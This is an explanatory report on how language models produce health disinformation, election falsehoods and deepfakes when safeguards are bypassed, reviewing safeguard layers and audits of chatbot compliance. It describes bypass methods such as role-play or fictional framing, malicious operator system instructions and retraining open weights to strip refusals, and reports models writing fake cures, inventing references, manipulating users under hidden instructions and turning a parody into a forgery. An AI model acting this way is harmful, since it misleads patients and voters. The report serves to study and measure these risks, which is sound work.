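# False Health Claims, Conspiracy Theories and Deepfakes from Language Models with Bypassed Safeguards

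## What are a model's safeguards, and what does it mean to bypass them?

A language model is a computer program that writes text. Developers build one by running a huge amount of writing through a network of numbers, called weights or parameters, and adjusting those numbers until the program can continue almost any passage fluently. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. The companies behind them use several measures, called safeguards or guardrails, to try to prevent some kinds of output, such as made-up medical claims, fabricated political stories and material for fraud. Some people find ways around the safeguards, while others remove them or use a model that lacks them.

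A language model can write fluently whether or not the content is true, so the skill that lets it write a clear leaflet about vaccines also lets it write one against them. Models also make unprompted errors, known as hallucinations, such as misstating a dose. Those are malfunctions, whereas a model that writes a persuasive case for a fake cure on request has done what the user intended.

Language models produce text, while generators trained on pictures, recordings or film produce images, voices and video. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from the product around it. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. One product may therefore generate both a script and the pictures for it. Each generator still needs its own safeguards, because a text model's refusal doesn't stop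 a voice program from reading out a script that someone wrote elsewhere.

### Terms for false content

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone makes or spreads in order to mislead. Usage varies, and *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) uses "misinformation" only for falsehoods that people spread inadvertently. The paper locates the intent in the person who exploits the model, so under its definitions the same text can change category as people share it. For example, a fake article about vaccines is disinformation when a campaigner orders it from a model, but misinformation when a worried parent believes it and forwards it.

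A conspiracy theory is a claim that a secret plot by powerful people caused an event. Some have proved true, but this report is concerned with poorly supported ones, such as the claim, used in Modi and colleagues' test, that genetically modified foods serve population control. A deepfake is an image, voice recording or video, made or altered by AI, that depicts something that did not happen. Text, such as a fake news article, is not a deepfake.

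### The layers of safeguard

The first safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. After training a model on general text, developers have people rate its answers, then adjust its weights to make highly rated answers more likely. If raters reward a refusal to write up a fake cancer cure, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. Developers also search for requests that slip through and train the model on those, a method called adversarial training. This method needs specific examples of failure, so it always lags behind the discovery of new ones. Training makes refusals more likely but doesn't guarantee them, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages with little training data.

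Developers can instead try to remove dangerous knowledge from the training text. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports early evidence that this works better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. False health claims are probably closer to the simple ones, since writing that sunscreen causes cancer takes no rare expertise. A model also has to know the myth to correct it.

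The trained model's only input is the text of the conversation and whatever else the product feeds into it. It cannot check who is typing or where the answer will end up. A novelist, a teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda, and a propagandist can all send the same prompt.

System instructions form the next layer. The operator, meaning whoever builds a product on a model, can give the model instructions before a user types anything. A bank might tell it to discuss only the bank's accounts. Developers also use these instructions as a safeguard. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company adjusts them in its products and adds more to steer the reply when a filter detects signs that a user wants spam or malware. System instructions cover only what their author foresaw, and the model follows them only as reliably as it was trained to. The larger weakness is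 that the operator writes them. A dishonest operator can use them to make a health chatbot lie rather than to keep it accurate, and users normally cannot read them.

Filters are separate programs that check the request before the model answers, the answer before the user receives it, or both. Anthropic builds its filters from versions of Claude and can run several at once, each covering one kind of violation. Because a filter can examine the answer, it may catch harmful text even when the question looked innocent. False content is hard to filter because an article claiming that a supplement shrinks tumours looks much like legitimate health writing, and telling them apart takes medical knowledge. A stricter filter also blocks more harmless requests, which Anthropic says it has to limit. Users can also break a task into smaller steps that each look harmless.

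Account monitoring draws on a longer record. One reply criticising a vaccine trial proves little, but four hundred of them, each in the voice of a different parent and all ordered by one account in an afternoon, suggest a campaign. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then examines the summaries for patterns that look like violations only in aggregate. Its main example is the automated influence operation, an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. The company can warn an account holder or close the account, but the text may already be in circulation by then. The provider's records do not show what a user does with the text on another site, and monitoring covers only activity on the provider's own servers.

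In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues compare layers of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a threat must pass through a hole in every slice. If three layers each miss one bad request in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one request in a thousand gets through all three. If the same rewording defeats all three, the figure is closer to one in ten. A filter built from the same family of models as the model it guards may well miss some of the same requests.

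Tests of leading models support part of that worry. According to the same update, skilled attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten tries. The failure rate on any single try may still be low, since a 7% chance each time would produce that result if the tries were independent. The figure comes from developers' reports on models released up to 2025 and covers hostile inputs in general, so it is not a rate for false health claims.

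### Four ways a model comes to write falsehoods

Bypassing a model's safeguards, or jailbreaking the model, means getting it to produce content the safeguards are meant to prevent. Some writers use "jailbreaking" only for cleverly worded requests. The evidence on false content covers four situations, only some of which involve the wording of a request.

One way to bypass safeguards is to reword a request so that they fail to detect it. In November 2025, Modi and colleagues put 90 requests about six health myths to six public chatbots. A third of the requests were direct and the rest were framed indirectly. Gemini refused every direct request but fulfilled nearly every indirect one, which suggests that its refusals depended more on phrasing than on substance. The provider's account monitoring still applies when a reworded request succeeds.

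An operator can also instruct the model to mislead, in which case the person chatting has not bypassed any safeguards and may not know that anyone else has. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a controlled study at Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro hidden instructions to push people towards one side of a choice. When the instructions called for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of the model's replies in conversations about public policy contained at least one. The figure was 8.8% when the instructions set the same kind of covert goal but told the model not to deceive.

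People can also bypass safeguards by retraining the model itself. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and further training can undo its tendency to refuse requests. Bengio and colleagues add that a developer cannot recall the weights after release. Whoever downloads the model can bypass every layer of safeguards at once, because they can retrain it, write its system instructions, run it without a filter and use it without an account that a provider could close. Retraining may also have effects beyond its target. The 2025 update cites models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers trained them to write insecure code.

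Finally, a model may comply with an undisguised request. Three of the six chatbots in Modi and colleagues' test fulfilled roughly half or more of the direct requests. One of the three, Microsoft's Copilot, had refused every direct request in a comparable test in 2023, so a product's safeguards can weaken from one version to the next. Compliance of this kind is not strictly a bypass, but it belongs with the others because closing every loophole in wording would not hinder a campaign that can get its text by asking directly.

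### From an attempt to a harm

A false article causes harm only if it reaches people, some of them believe it, and some of those act on it. Persuasion researchers have long divided the process into steps like these. The psychologist William McGuire counted twelve, beginning with exposure and attention, according to a summary by The Communication Initiative. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use a shorter version from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. They point out that almost all research on persuasion by language models had measured only acceptance.

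For content from a language model, the chain can take the form of a product:

harm = attempts × compliance rate × reach × change of belief × action × harm per action

The compliance rate is the share of requests for false content that a model fulfils without correction or disclaimer. Reach is the average number of people who see each item. The next two factors are the share of those people whose belief changes and the share of the persuaded who act on the new belief. The last factor is the average damage from each act. The table shows made-up numbers for a hypothetical campaign promoting a fake remedy.

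| Factor | Invented value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 requests | 10,000 requests |
| Compliance rate | 1 in 2 | 5,000 false articles |
| Reach | 200 readers per article | 1,000,000 readers |
| Change of belief | 1 in 50 | 20,000 people persuaded |
| Action | 1 in 20 | 1,000 people who take the remedy |
| Harm per action | 1 in 10 | 100 people injured |

If each article reached 2 readers instead of 200, with everything else the same, the campaign would injure one person instead of 100. If each article still reached 200 readers but the safeguards failed completely and the model fulfilled every request, the number injured would rise from 100 to 200. Compliance could not raise it further, because a compliance rate cannot exceed 100%. Reach has no such limit and can differ between two posts by a factor of a million, so a high compliance rate alone is a poor guide to the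 size of the harm.

Chen and colleagues measured how many people would talk to a persuasive chatbot. They showed 8,253 people an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for doing so, and 73 of them, under 1%, held a conversation of at least two statements. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. If each conversation shifted support by five percentage points, the result would be about 57,000 votes, or roughly four for every 10,000 people shown the advertisement. This estimate doesn't cover disinformation, because the chatbot argued ordinary political positions, using models from 2024 and early 2025. It may also be too high, since it assumes that the chatbot persuades people as well in the real world as in a survey. For video advertisements, the median expert the team consulted expected the real-world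 effect to be only 14% of the survey effect.

The marginal effect of a bypass is the harm that occurs with a bypassed model minus the harm that would have occurred without it. Even a correct total of the harm does not measure this. If the invented campaigners could have produced 4,000 of their 5,000 articles by hand or with another tool, and those articles would have been just as harmful, the bypass accounts for 20 of the 100 injuries.

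Multiplying averages is safe only when the factors vary independently, and these don't. The number of attempts depends on whether models comply, because a refused user may try again or switch models, and an easy success invites more requests. Reach and belief are also related. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) estimates how 13,206 vaccine-related links affected the vaccination intentions of about 233 million American users. Unflagged links that encouraged doubt had 46 times the impact of flagged misinformation. CIDRAP's news summary of the research, *Study*, adds that flagged posts had more effect per viewer, but far fewer people saw them.

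Multiplying average reach by average persuasion can greatly overstate how many people a set of posts persuades. If one post reaches 100 people and persuades 10% of them, and another reaches 10,000 and persuades 0.1%, each persuades ten people, or twenty in total. Their average reach is 5,050 and their average persuasion rate is 5.05%, so multiplying these averages and doubling the result for two posts gives about 510, some 25 times too many. The error arises because the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and here the covariance is strongly negative. McGuire's scheme suggests that such links are common, because one feature of a message, such as an appeal to fear, can help at one step and hurt at another.

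A model's effect on people's beliefs can also differ from its effect on their actions. When Akbulut and colleagues had people choose between two fictitious food supplements, a model instructed to manipulate them reversed more preferences than static information cards did. However, the team found no significant difference in whether people then gave up money for a trial of the supplement or asked to consult an adviser.

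Some harms do not depend on every part of the chain. A scammer who uses a cloned voice to persuade one executive to transfer millions reaches only one person, but that person's action causes very large harm. Certain deepfakes, including sexual images of children, do damage even when every viewer knows they are fake, so the harm does not depend on changing anyone's beliefs.

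## How often do models write false content when asked?

The compliance rate is the easiest factor in that chain to measure. Researchers send a chatbot a fixed set of requests for false content and count how many it fulfils. Such audits have found rates from 0% to 100% since 2023. The rate depends heavily on the product, the wording and language of the request, who gives the instructions, and what the researchers count as fulfilment.

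### The 2023 benchmark

An Australian-led group ran three of the main audits of health claims. *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024) was the first. In September 2023, the group asked five chatbots for blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer, making 40 direct requests to each. ChatGPT wrote all 40 posts, Google's Bard (the forerunner of Gemini) wrote 37, and Meta's Llama 2, accessed through the website HuggingChat, wrote 36. Claude 2 and Microsoft's Copilot wrote none, and both also refused 80 further requests that used role-play or a fictional frame.

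Copilot and ChatGPT both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so Microsoft had probably added safeguards around the model. Claude's refusals seem to have come from the model itself, because it gave similar ones when the team used it through a different website.

Twelve weeks later the team ran a smaller version of the test. Copilot now wrote both kinds of post on direct request, while ChatGPT did so only when the team used indirect wording. Llama 2 and Bard's new model, Gemini Pro, still wrote the sunscreen and diet posts on request, but refused to claim that vaccines cause autism, even when the team used indirect wording. A model's compliance rate therefore depends partly on the topics tested.

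Newer models have replaced all of these, and the figures are now useful mainly as a baseline.

### Election content

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024. Its 2,200 requests were for an imaginary British disinformation campaign. Half dealt with false voting rules in particular towns, such as a changed polling date, and half with invented stories about 50 members of parliament. The requests covered each stage of the campaign, from the news item to the fake accounts, their posts and the replies. None of them tried to bypass the models' safeguards. Only three models (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) explicitly refused more than 10% of the requests in either half.

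Models that rarely refuse a request may still fail to fulfil it. The five oldest models rarely refused, but their replies were often muddled or missed the point. They produced 83.5% of the replies that the team classed as either incoherent or "soft" refusals, which avoid the request without openly declining it.

Many of the requests also gave little reason for refusal. One in eleven was only for a short profile of a left-wing or right-wing resident of some town, and one of the four stories about politicians was that they had approved a nuclear power station. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much of the content looks harmless. A model without web access can't check whether a town has moved its polling date, but its training text includes plenty of medical writing that contradicts the sunscreen claim. The low refusal rates are therefore weaker evidence of a failed safeguard than the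 2023 health results.

The three models that did refuse requests refused more often when asked for a right-wing voice than a left-wing one, and more often when the target was a woman or a Labour politician. Llama 2 refused 67% of the requests about politicians but also 8% of harmless election questions, according to *Can AI win elections*, a summary of the research by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused none of the harmless questions, so a model can refuse some of this material and still answer ordinary voters' questions.

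### When the operator gives the instructions

In the audits above, the user wanted the false content. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, tested the case where the operator wants it and the user doesn't. They accessed five models through the programming interfaces that companies use to build products, and gave each one system instructions to answer health questions incorrectly in an authoritative, scientific tone. They then asked each chatbot ten health questions, twice each.

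Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers all 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times. The false answers included claims that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. The overall rate of 88% doesn't describe any of the five models well, and it would have been different with another choice of models. Claude 2 had refused every user request for disinformation in 2023, but its successor Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed a dishonest operator's instructions in 40% of its answers.

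The researchers also searched OpenAI's GPT Store, a public catalogue of customised chatbots, for any that seemed to give false health answers. The ones they found gave false answers 97% of the time, according to RT's *AI chatbot safeguards fail to stop health disinformation*. Because the team was looking for suspicious chatbots, that figure does not measure how common they are in the store.

### DeepSeek and repeated attempts

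*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared two open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with five versions of OpenAI's models in ChatGPT and Copilot. The team ran its tests in February and March 2025, so the models were well over a year old when the paper came out in November 2026.

Seven models each received 50 requests for a false medical statement with two supporting references. If a model refused the direct request, the researchers framed it as fiction, then tried role-play, then repeated the role-play in a new conversation. Of the 350 requests, 126 (36%) succeeded directly, 174 (50%) succeeded in a later round, and 50 (14%) failed in all four rounds.

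| Model | Fulfilled on direct request | Fulfilled by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| GPT-4o with reasoning, in Copilot | 19 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek's safeguards were the weakest. That is true when a user keeps trying, but the Copilot version complied with single, plain requests slightly more often than either DeepSeek model, though a gap that small could be chance.

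The choice of claims probably raised all of these figures. The team used 14 claims, one for each medical specialty, and some of them, such as the claim that coffee is bad for the heart, have no settled answer. The totals count an argument for that claim as disinformation, just as they do an argument that smoking is healthy, which was also on the list.

The references were often false too. The researchers checked 600 and found that 336 did not exist and another 51 were real papers that did not support the claim. The prompt had asked for genuine references, so some of the invented ones may be ordinary errors rather than compliance with the request for false content.

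### The November 2025 audit

The most complete comparison of public chatbots is by Modi and colleagues, from November 2025. It covered the two claims from the original benchmark and the myths that vaccines cause autism, that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, that genetically modified foods serve population control, and that sugar causes cancer. All the requests were in English, and half of the indirect ones used role-play while the other half used a fictional frame. The team used the ordinary public websites with default settings and started a new conversation each time. The table compares the results with those Menz and colleagues obtained from each product or its nearest predecessor.

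| Chatbot and model | Direct, September 2023 | Direct, November 2025 | Role-play, November 2025 | Fictional frame, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 40 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 37 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 0 of 40 | 14 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
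| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 36 of 40 | 14 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | not tested | 19 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

Across all six chatbots, 26% of direct requests produced false content, compared with 49% of requests that used role-play and 57% of those that used a fictional frame. Between the 2023 test and the later one, ChatGPT went from complying with every request to complying with none, Claude stayed at zero, Gemini improved only on direct requests, and Copilot got worse. Meta's rate fell, but its two figures are hardly comparable because the 2023 test used Llama 2 through another company's website and covered only two topics.

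The move to GPT-5 did not cause Copilot's decline, because Copilot was already writing the posts in December 2023, when it still ran on GPT-4. Some of ChatGPT's improvement may come from a change in the counting rule. In 2023, 37 of its 40 posts carried a note that the content was fictional or that readers should check it with a doctor. Menz and colleagues counted those posts, whereas the later audit left out any text with a clear disclaimer.

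Gemini's row shows how much its refusals depended on phrasing. All three sets of requests were for the same six falsehoods, and an article about sunscreen and cancer would do the same damage whichever request produced it. A safeguard based on the content of the answer should have blocked a similar share of requests in all three columns.

The coders counted a text only if it presented the claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer. Google may have chosen to allow fiction because novelists need characters who believe false things, but that doesn't explain these results very well, though it could explain a story in which a character distrusts sunscreen. ChatGPT and Claude refused the same indirect requests every time, so the weakness is not inherent in this kind of wording. Indirect wording also doesn't always increase compliance, since role-play lowered Grok's from 19 to 10.

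*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Omar and colleagues, who ran 3.4 million prompts through 20 models. They found that safety filters could not reliably distinguish true claims from invented ones when the claims were written in familiar clinical language.

### Languages and countries

Most of these audits used only English, but *To Lie or Not to Lie* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight languages. It collected false claims that had circulated in eight parts of the world, turned them into 440 requests for articles, and translated each request into every language. Native speakers judged whether the models had complied. For claims about Nigeria, Meta's Llama 3.3 fulfilled 69% of the requests in English, 88% in Urdu and 100% in Nepali. For claims about Cameroon, GPT-4o fulfilled 77% in English,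 93% in French and 100% in Urdu.

To separate the effect of the country from that of the story, the team then kept each claim the same and changed the country. They tested 195 countries with Llama 3.3 and used the same model to grade 669,280 replies. In English, the compliance rate was about 66% for the United States and the United Kingdom, 82% for Yemen and 83% for Eswatini. Rates tended to be higher for countries with a lower Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlation was −0.355, so the index accounts for about an eighth of the variation between countries. The researchers found no significant relationship in Nepali, Farsi or Urdu.

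Khan and colleagues suggest that poorer countries appear less in the training text, which would leave a model with less information that contradicts a false story. They haven't established this, and they found no significant link between compliance in each language and that language's share of a large web collection.

The ranking of languages is also less reliable than the gap between countries. English had the lowest rates in the human-graded test, but in the larger run, country averages ranged from 56% to 75% in French, compared with 63% to 83% in English. Rates for Nepali fell from above 97% in the human-graded test to between 73% and 87% in the larger run. The two runs used different sets of requests, and the grading model disagreed with human judges about one time in ten, so differences of a few points between languages mean little.

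The subject of the request mattered more than either. In English, 41% of requests that named a public figure succeeded, compared with 88% of those that named a religious group. Developers may have trained models to avoid defaming individuals without giving the same attention to groups.

### Models from 2026

Newer models have since replaced most of those in the November 2025 audit. Researchers published tests of the newer models in August and September 2026, but these mostly measure whether a chatbot agrees with a false claim, not whether it will write one when asked.

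de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put leading questions about American elections to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark in June 2026. Each question took a false or misleading claim for granted, and each model received 50 in English and 50 in Spanish. The models refuted the claim in 91% of the English answers and 89% of the Spanish ones. They endorsed it in only 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones, and nearly all the rest were evasive.

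The models did worse on claims that journalists had covered less. Only Grok refuted a claim about the illegal collection of other people's ballots in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues call their results a best case because they asked each question only once, while real users argue back.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) similarly found that every chatbot corrected the false premise of a question that assumed Ukraine had bombed one of its own monasteries. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the monitoring company NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of its news prompts, up from 18% in 2024. These tests asked different questions, so their results don't show whether chatbots improved in between.

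The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested whether chatbots would agree with election conspiracy theories and whether they would help create false content. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, describes the work in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The chatbots disputed every conspiracy theory, even after the researchers pressed them, but all of them gave general advice on making content convincing. When the team asked for a hundred ready-made instructions for generating fake evidence, most chatbots refused, but Grok supplied them. Every image tool then produced at least some deceptive pictures. One ChatGPT model declined to forge a government document and offered a clearly marked parody instead, but a second ChatGPT model turned that parody into the forgery.

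The same chatbot can therefore tell a voter that a theory is false and help a campaigner spread it. A refutation rate of 91% does not imply a low rate of compliance with requests for false content. For the newest models, there is much less evidence on compliance than on agreement with false claims.

### What counts as disinformation

Every compliance rate depends on how people judge each reply. In the November 2025 audit, two researchers read all 540 replies and counted a reply as compliant if it presented a false health claim as fact, without a correction, refutation or disclaimer. They agreed on every reply, which suggests that most were clear-cut. However, one of them had also submitted the requests and so could have known which chatbot wrote each reply. Yang and colleagues guarded against this by removing the formatting and hiding the models' names from the doctors who graded the replies.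 On the safeguard test, the doctors' agreement was 0.89 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Larger audits use a model as the grader. Williams and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo sort replies into four classes and compared its labels with their own on a sample of 100. It correctly identified 98% of the true refusals, but 16% of the replies it labelled as refusals were something else. Overcounting refusals in this way makes models look somewhat safer than they are.

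The scoring rule can affect the result more than the choice of grader. Under the rule Menz and colleagues used, ChatGPT scored 40 out of 40 in 2023. If any disclaimer had disqualified a post, it would have scored 3 out of 40. Which rule is better depends on who will read the text. A disclaimer may protect someone who asks a chatbot a question and reads the whole answer, but a propagandist can delete it before posting. Menz and colleagues point out that the disclaimers came at the very end, where they were easy to remove. The looser rule therefore gives a more realistic estimate of what a campaign could obtain.

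### How much 30 requests can tell us

Small samples leave a lot of room for chance. Suppose a chatbot fulfils a share *p* of all such requests, and that each request is independent of the others. The chance that it refuses all 30 is

(1 − *p*)³⁰

A chatbot that writes false content in response to 10% of requests would still refuse all 30 requests in a test about 4% of the time. At a rate of 9.5%, it would do so 5% of the time. By convention, a rate is compatible with the data if it would produce a result at least this extreme at least 5% of the time, so a score of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. At a rate of 9.5%, a campaign that sent 1,000 requests would obtain about 95 articles from a chatbot that had refused every request in the test. ChatGPT and Claude each refused 90 requests, which lowers the limit to about 3%.

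Copilot complied with 14 of 30 direct requests (47%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 64%), and Grok complied with 19 of 30 (63%, with an interval of about 46% to 78%). These intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, overlap so much that it's unclear from the audit which chatbot was more compliant on direct requests. But Gemini's increase from 0 to 30 is far too large to be due to chance.

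Even these intervals are too narrow, because the requests are not really independent. Thirty requests about six myths amount to roughly five per myth, and a model that refuses one request about vaccines and autism will probably refuse the other four. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of requests, *m* is the number per topic, and *r* measures how closely the results within a topic match, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical. If *r* is 0.5, the 30 requests give only as much information as 10 independent ones, and a score of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. If *r* is 1, they give only as much as 6, and the limit rises to 39%. The 50 requests in the DeepSeek comparison have the same problem because they cover only 14 claims.

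The intervals describe what would happen if researchers sent more requests of the same kind. No formula corrects for their choice of topics and wordings, and a propagandist can use different ones.

### Compliance and harm

Even a low compliance rate may do little to stop someone from getting false content. At a rate of 5%, a user would need 20 tries on average to get an article, if each try were independent. Producing the text is also only one step toward harm, and these compliance rates don't show whether anyone would see it or believe it. In 2023 Bard produced its 37 posts about cancer in 23 minutes, but finding readers for them would have taken much longer.

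## What makes the false content convincing?

Most of the techniques for making a false article look credible are older than language models. The text imitates sources that readers have good reason to trust, such as journal papers, doctors' explanations and former patients' stories. A language model can write all the text, including a video script. Voice, image and video generators supply the speaker, and sometimes a picture that looks like medical evidence. *Generative AI and health misinformation* describes this pairing, in which synthetic sound and video act out a false story that a language model has written.

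### The written ingredients

A reference suggests that somebody has done the research and that anyone can check it, which reassures even readers who never look it up. Language models produce references easily because their training text is full of them, and they can fill in a plausible author, journal and year whether or not the paper exists. More than half of the references that Yang and colleagues checked did not exist. Real papers that don't support the claim are harder to catch, because a reader has to open and understand them.

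In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture of real and invented names in news-style articles. They had seven recent language models write false or misleading articles on 60 topics in health, politics, finance and other fields, then used an AI agent with web search to check the names and claims. When the models made up a story from nothing, the real names mostly belonged to institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, while the invented ones mostly belonged to experts and press contacts. A reader who looks up one of these real institutions will find it. The team also rated how authoritative each article's sources looked. Articles with higher ratings tended to name more real people and organisations, but their claims were hardly more likely to hold up when checked.

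Technical vocabulary has a similar effect. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* calls it "clinical language shielding", meaning that readers judge the language because they can't judge the claim. The article argues that this works better in health than in politics, where people expect some spin. That is plausible but untested. The article itself lists it as a hypothesis that people are more likely to believe a false claim in clinical terms than the same claim in everyday words.

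A model can also present a false claim as a chain of causes and effects, for example that tumours need sugar, a certain diet removes sugar, and the diet therefore starves the tumour. The first step is partly true, and a reader who accepts it may not notice that the second is false. The same article describes a randomised experiment in which misleading AI explanations made even medical students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while accurate explanations produced no significant improvement. The experiment compared false explanations with true ones, though, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from orderly reasoning.

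Testimonials don't need expertise to be convincing. *Fake Doctor Reviews Look More Trustworthy Than Real Ones, Study Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that fake reviews of doctors often contain detailed personal health stories and can look more trustworthy than real patients' reviews. Readers have almost no way to check such stories, because medical records are private and a first name and home town aren't enough to identify someone. Even a true testimonial can mislead, because the patient might have recovered without the remedy.

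Language models can produce all of these ingredients quickly and in bulk. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) summarises an early test in which Menz and colleagues generated 102 false articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes in 65 minutes and 20 realistic images in under two minutes. One person can therefore support a claim with a website, a few patient stories and a set of social media profiles that all seem to agree. People reasonably give more weight to a claim when several independent sources support it, but sources created by the same person should count as only one. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption* calls this the "synthetic chorus effect" and predicts that going from two channels to four adds more trust than going from one to two. No study has tested the effect directly.

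### The cloned doctor and the invented one

A face and a voice are the main things a language model can't supply. *Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in September 2026, classifies fake doctors. According to *That Medical Supplement Ad May Be A Deepfake AI Doctor* (Campbell, 2026), the uses Athni identifies include product endorsements, disinformation, engagement farming and phishing. Engagement farming collects views and followers, which the account's owner can later turn into money. Phishing tricks people into handing over passwords or personal details. A single video can serve several of these purposes, and in engagement farming and phishing the medical claim may only be bait.

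Baydili and colleagues also distinguish between impersonating a real clinician and presenting a fictitious person as one. A fake of a real doctor exploits that doctor's existing reputation. Viewers recognise the face, and may feel they know a doctor they have watched on television for years. Fakes of CNN's Sanjay Gupta deceived even some of his acquaintances, according to Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026). The doctor's expertise doesn't have to match the product, since one set of fakes used a professor of child health to sell menopause supplements.

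A video of an invented doctor can't rely on a real person's reputation, so it has to make the doctor seem credible through a title, a white coat, a calm manner and perhaps grey hair. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption* cites an experiment in which people gave higher trust ratings to AI doctors who looked older. The article takes this as a sign that the makers of deepfakes deliberately exploit such biases, but the experiment measured only viewers' ratings, not the makers' intentions.

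A search of the medical register should expose an invented doctor, but it will confirm that a cloned doctor exists and is qualified. Only a cloned doctor, however, is a real person who can publicly deny having made the video. A recognised face is probably more persuasive than an invented one. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption* predicts that belief increases from plain text to an anonymous avatar, and increases most from the avatar to a familiar doctor, but this too is only a hypothesis.

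### How well people recognise fakes

A recording can contain good or bad medical advice whether the doctor in it is real or an AI clone. Most experiments test only whether people can tell that AI made something, not whether they can judge its claims.

*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 people aged 18 to 30. Each person saw 20 real and 20 generated faces for 2.75 seconds each, and heard 20 real and 20 cloned voices once each. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a similar task to four radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience. They judged 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 generated ones, all showing signs of disease.

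Fakes outnumbered real images four to one in the X-ray test, so a radiologist who called everything fake would have been right 80% of the time. The table therefore gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fakes that people caught and the share of genuine items that they accepted. Guessing gives 50% on this measure in both experiments.

| Material | Judges | Fakes taken for real | Genuine items taken for real | Balanced accuracy |
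|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 172 young adults | 43% | 74% | 65.5% |
| Voices | The same 172 | 49% | 56% | 54.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 4 radiologists | 55% | 92% | 68.7% |

The young adults did little better than chance at telling real voices from fake ones, and their confidence didn't predict whether they were right. They also tended to call things real, even though they knew some were fake. Ivory and colleagues suggest that this tendency may be stronger in ordinary life, where nobody warns viewers to expect fakes. But viewers at home can replay a video, look up the speaker or ask someone else.

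The radiologists seldom doubted a genuine X-ray, but they missed more than half of the fakes. They caught between 30% and 64% of them, depending on the generator and how the team used it. Even a radiologist's suspicion would be weak evidence if fakes were rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 X-rays were fake. At the study's rates, a radiologist would flag 45 of the fakes and about 750 of the genuine images, so only about one flagged image in 18 would be fake.

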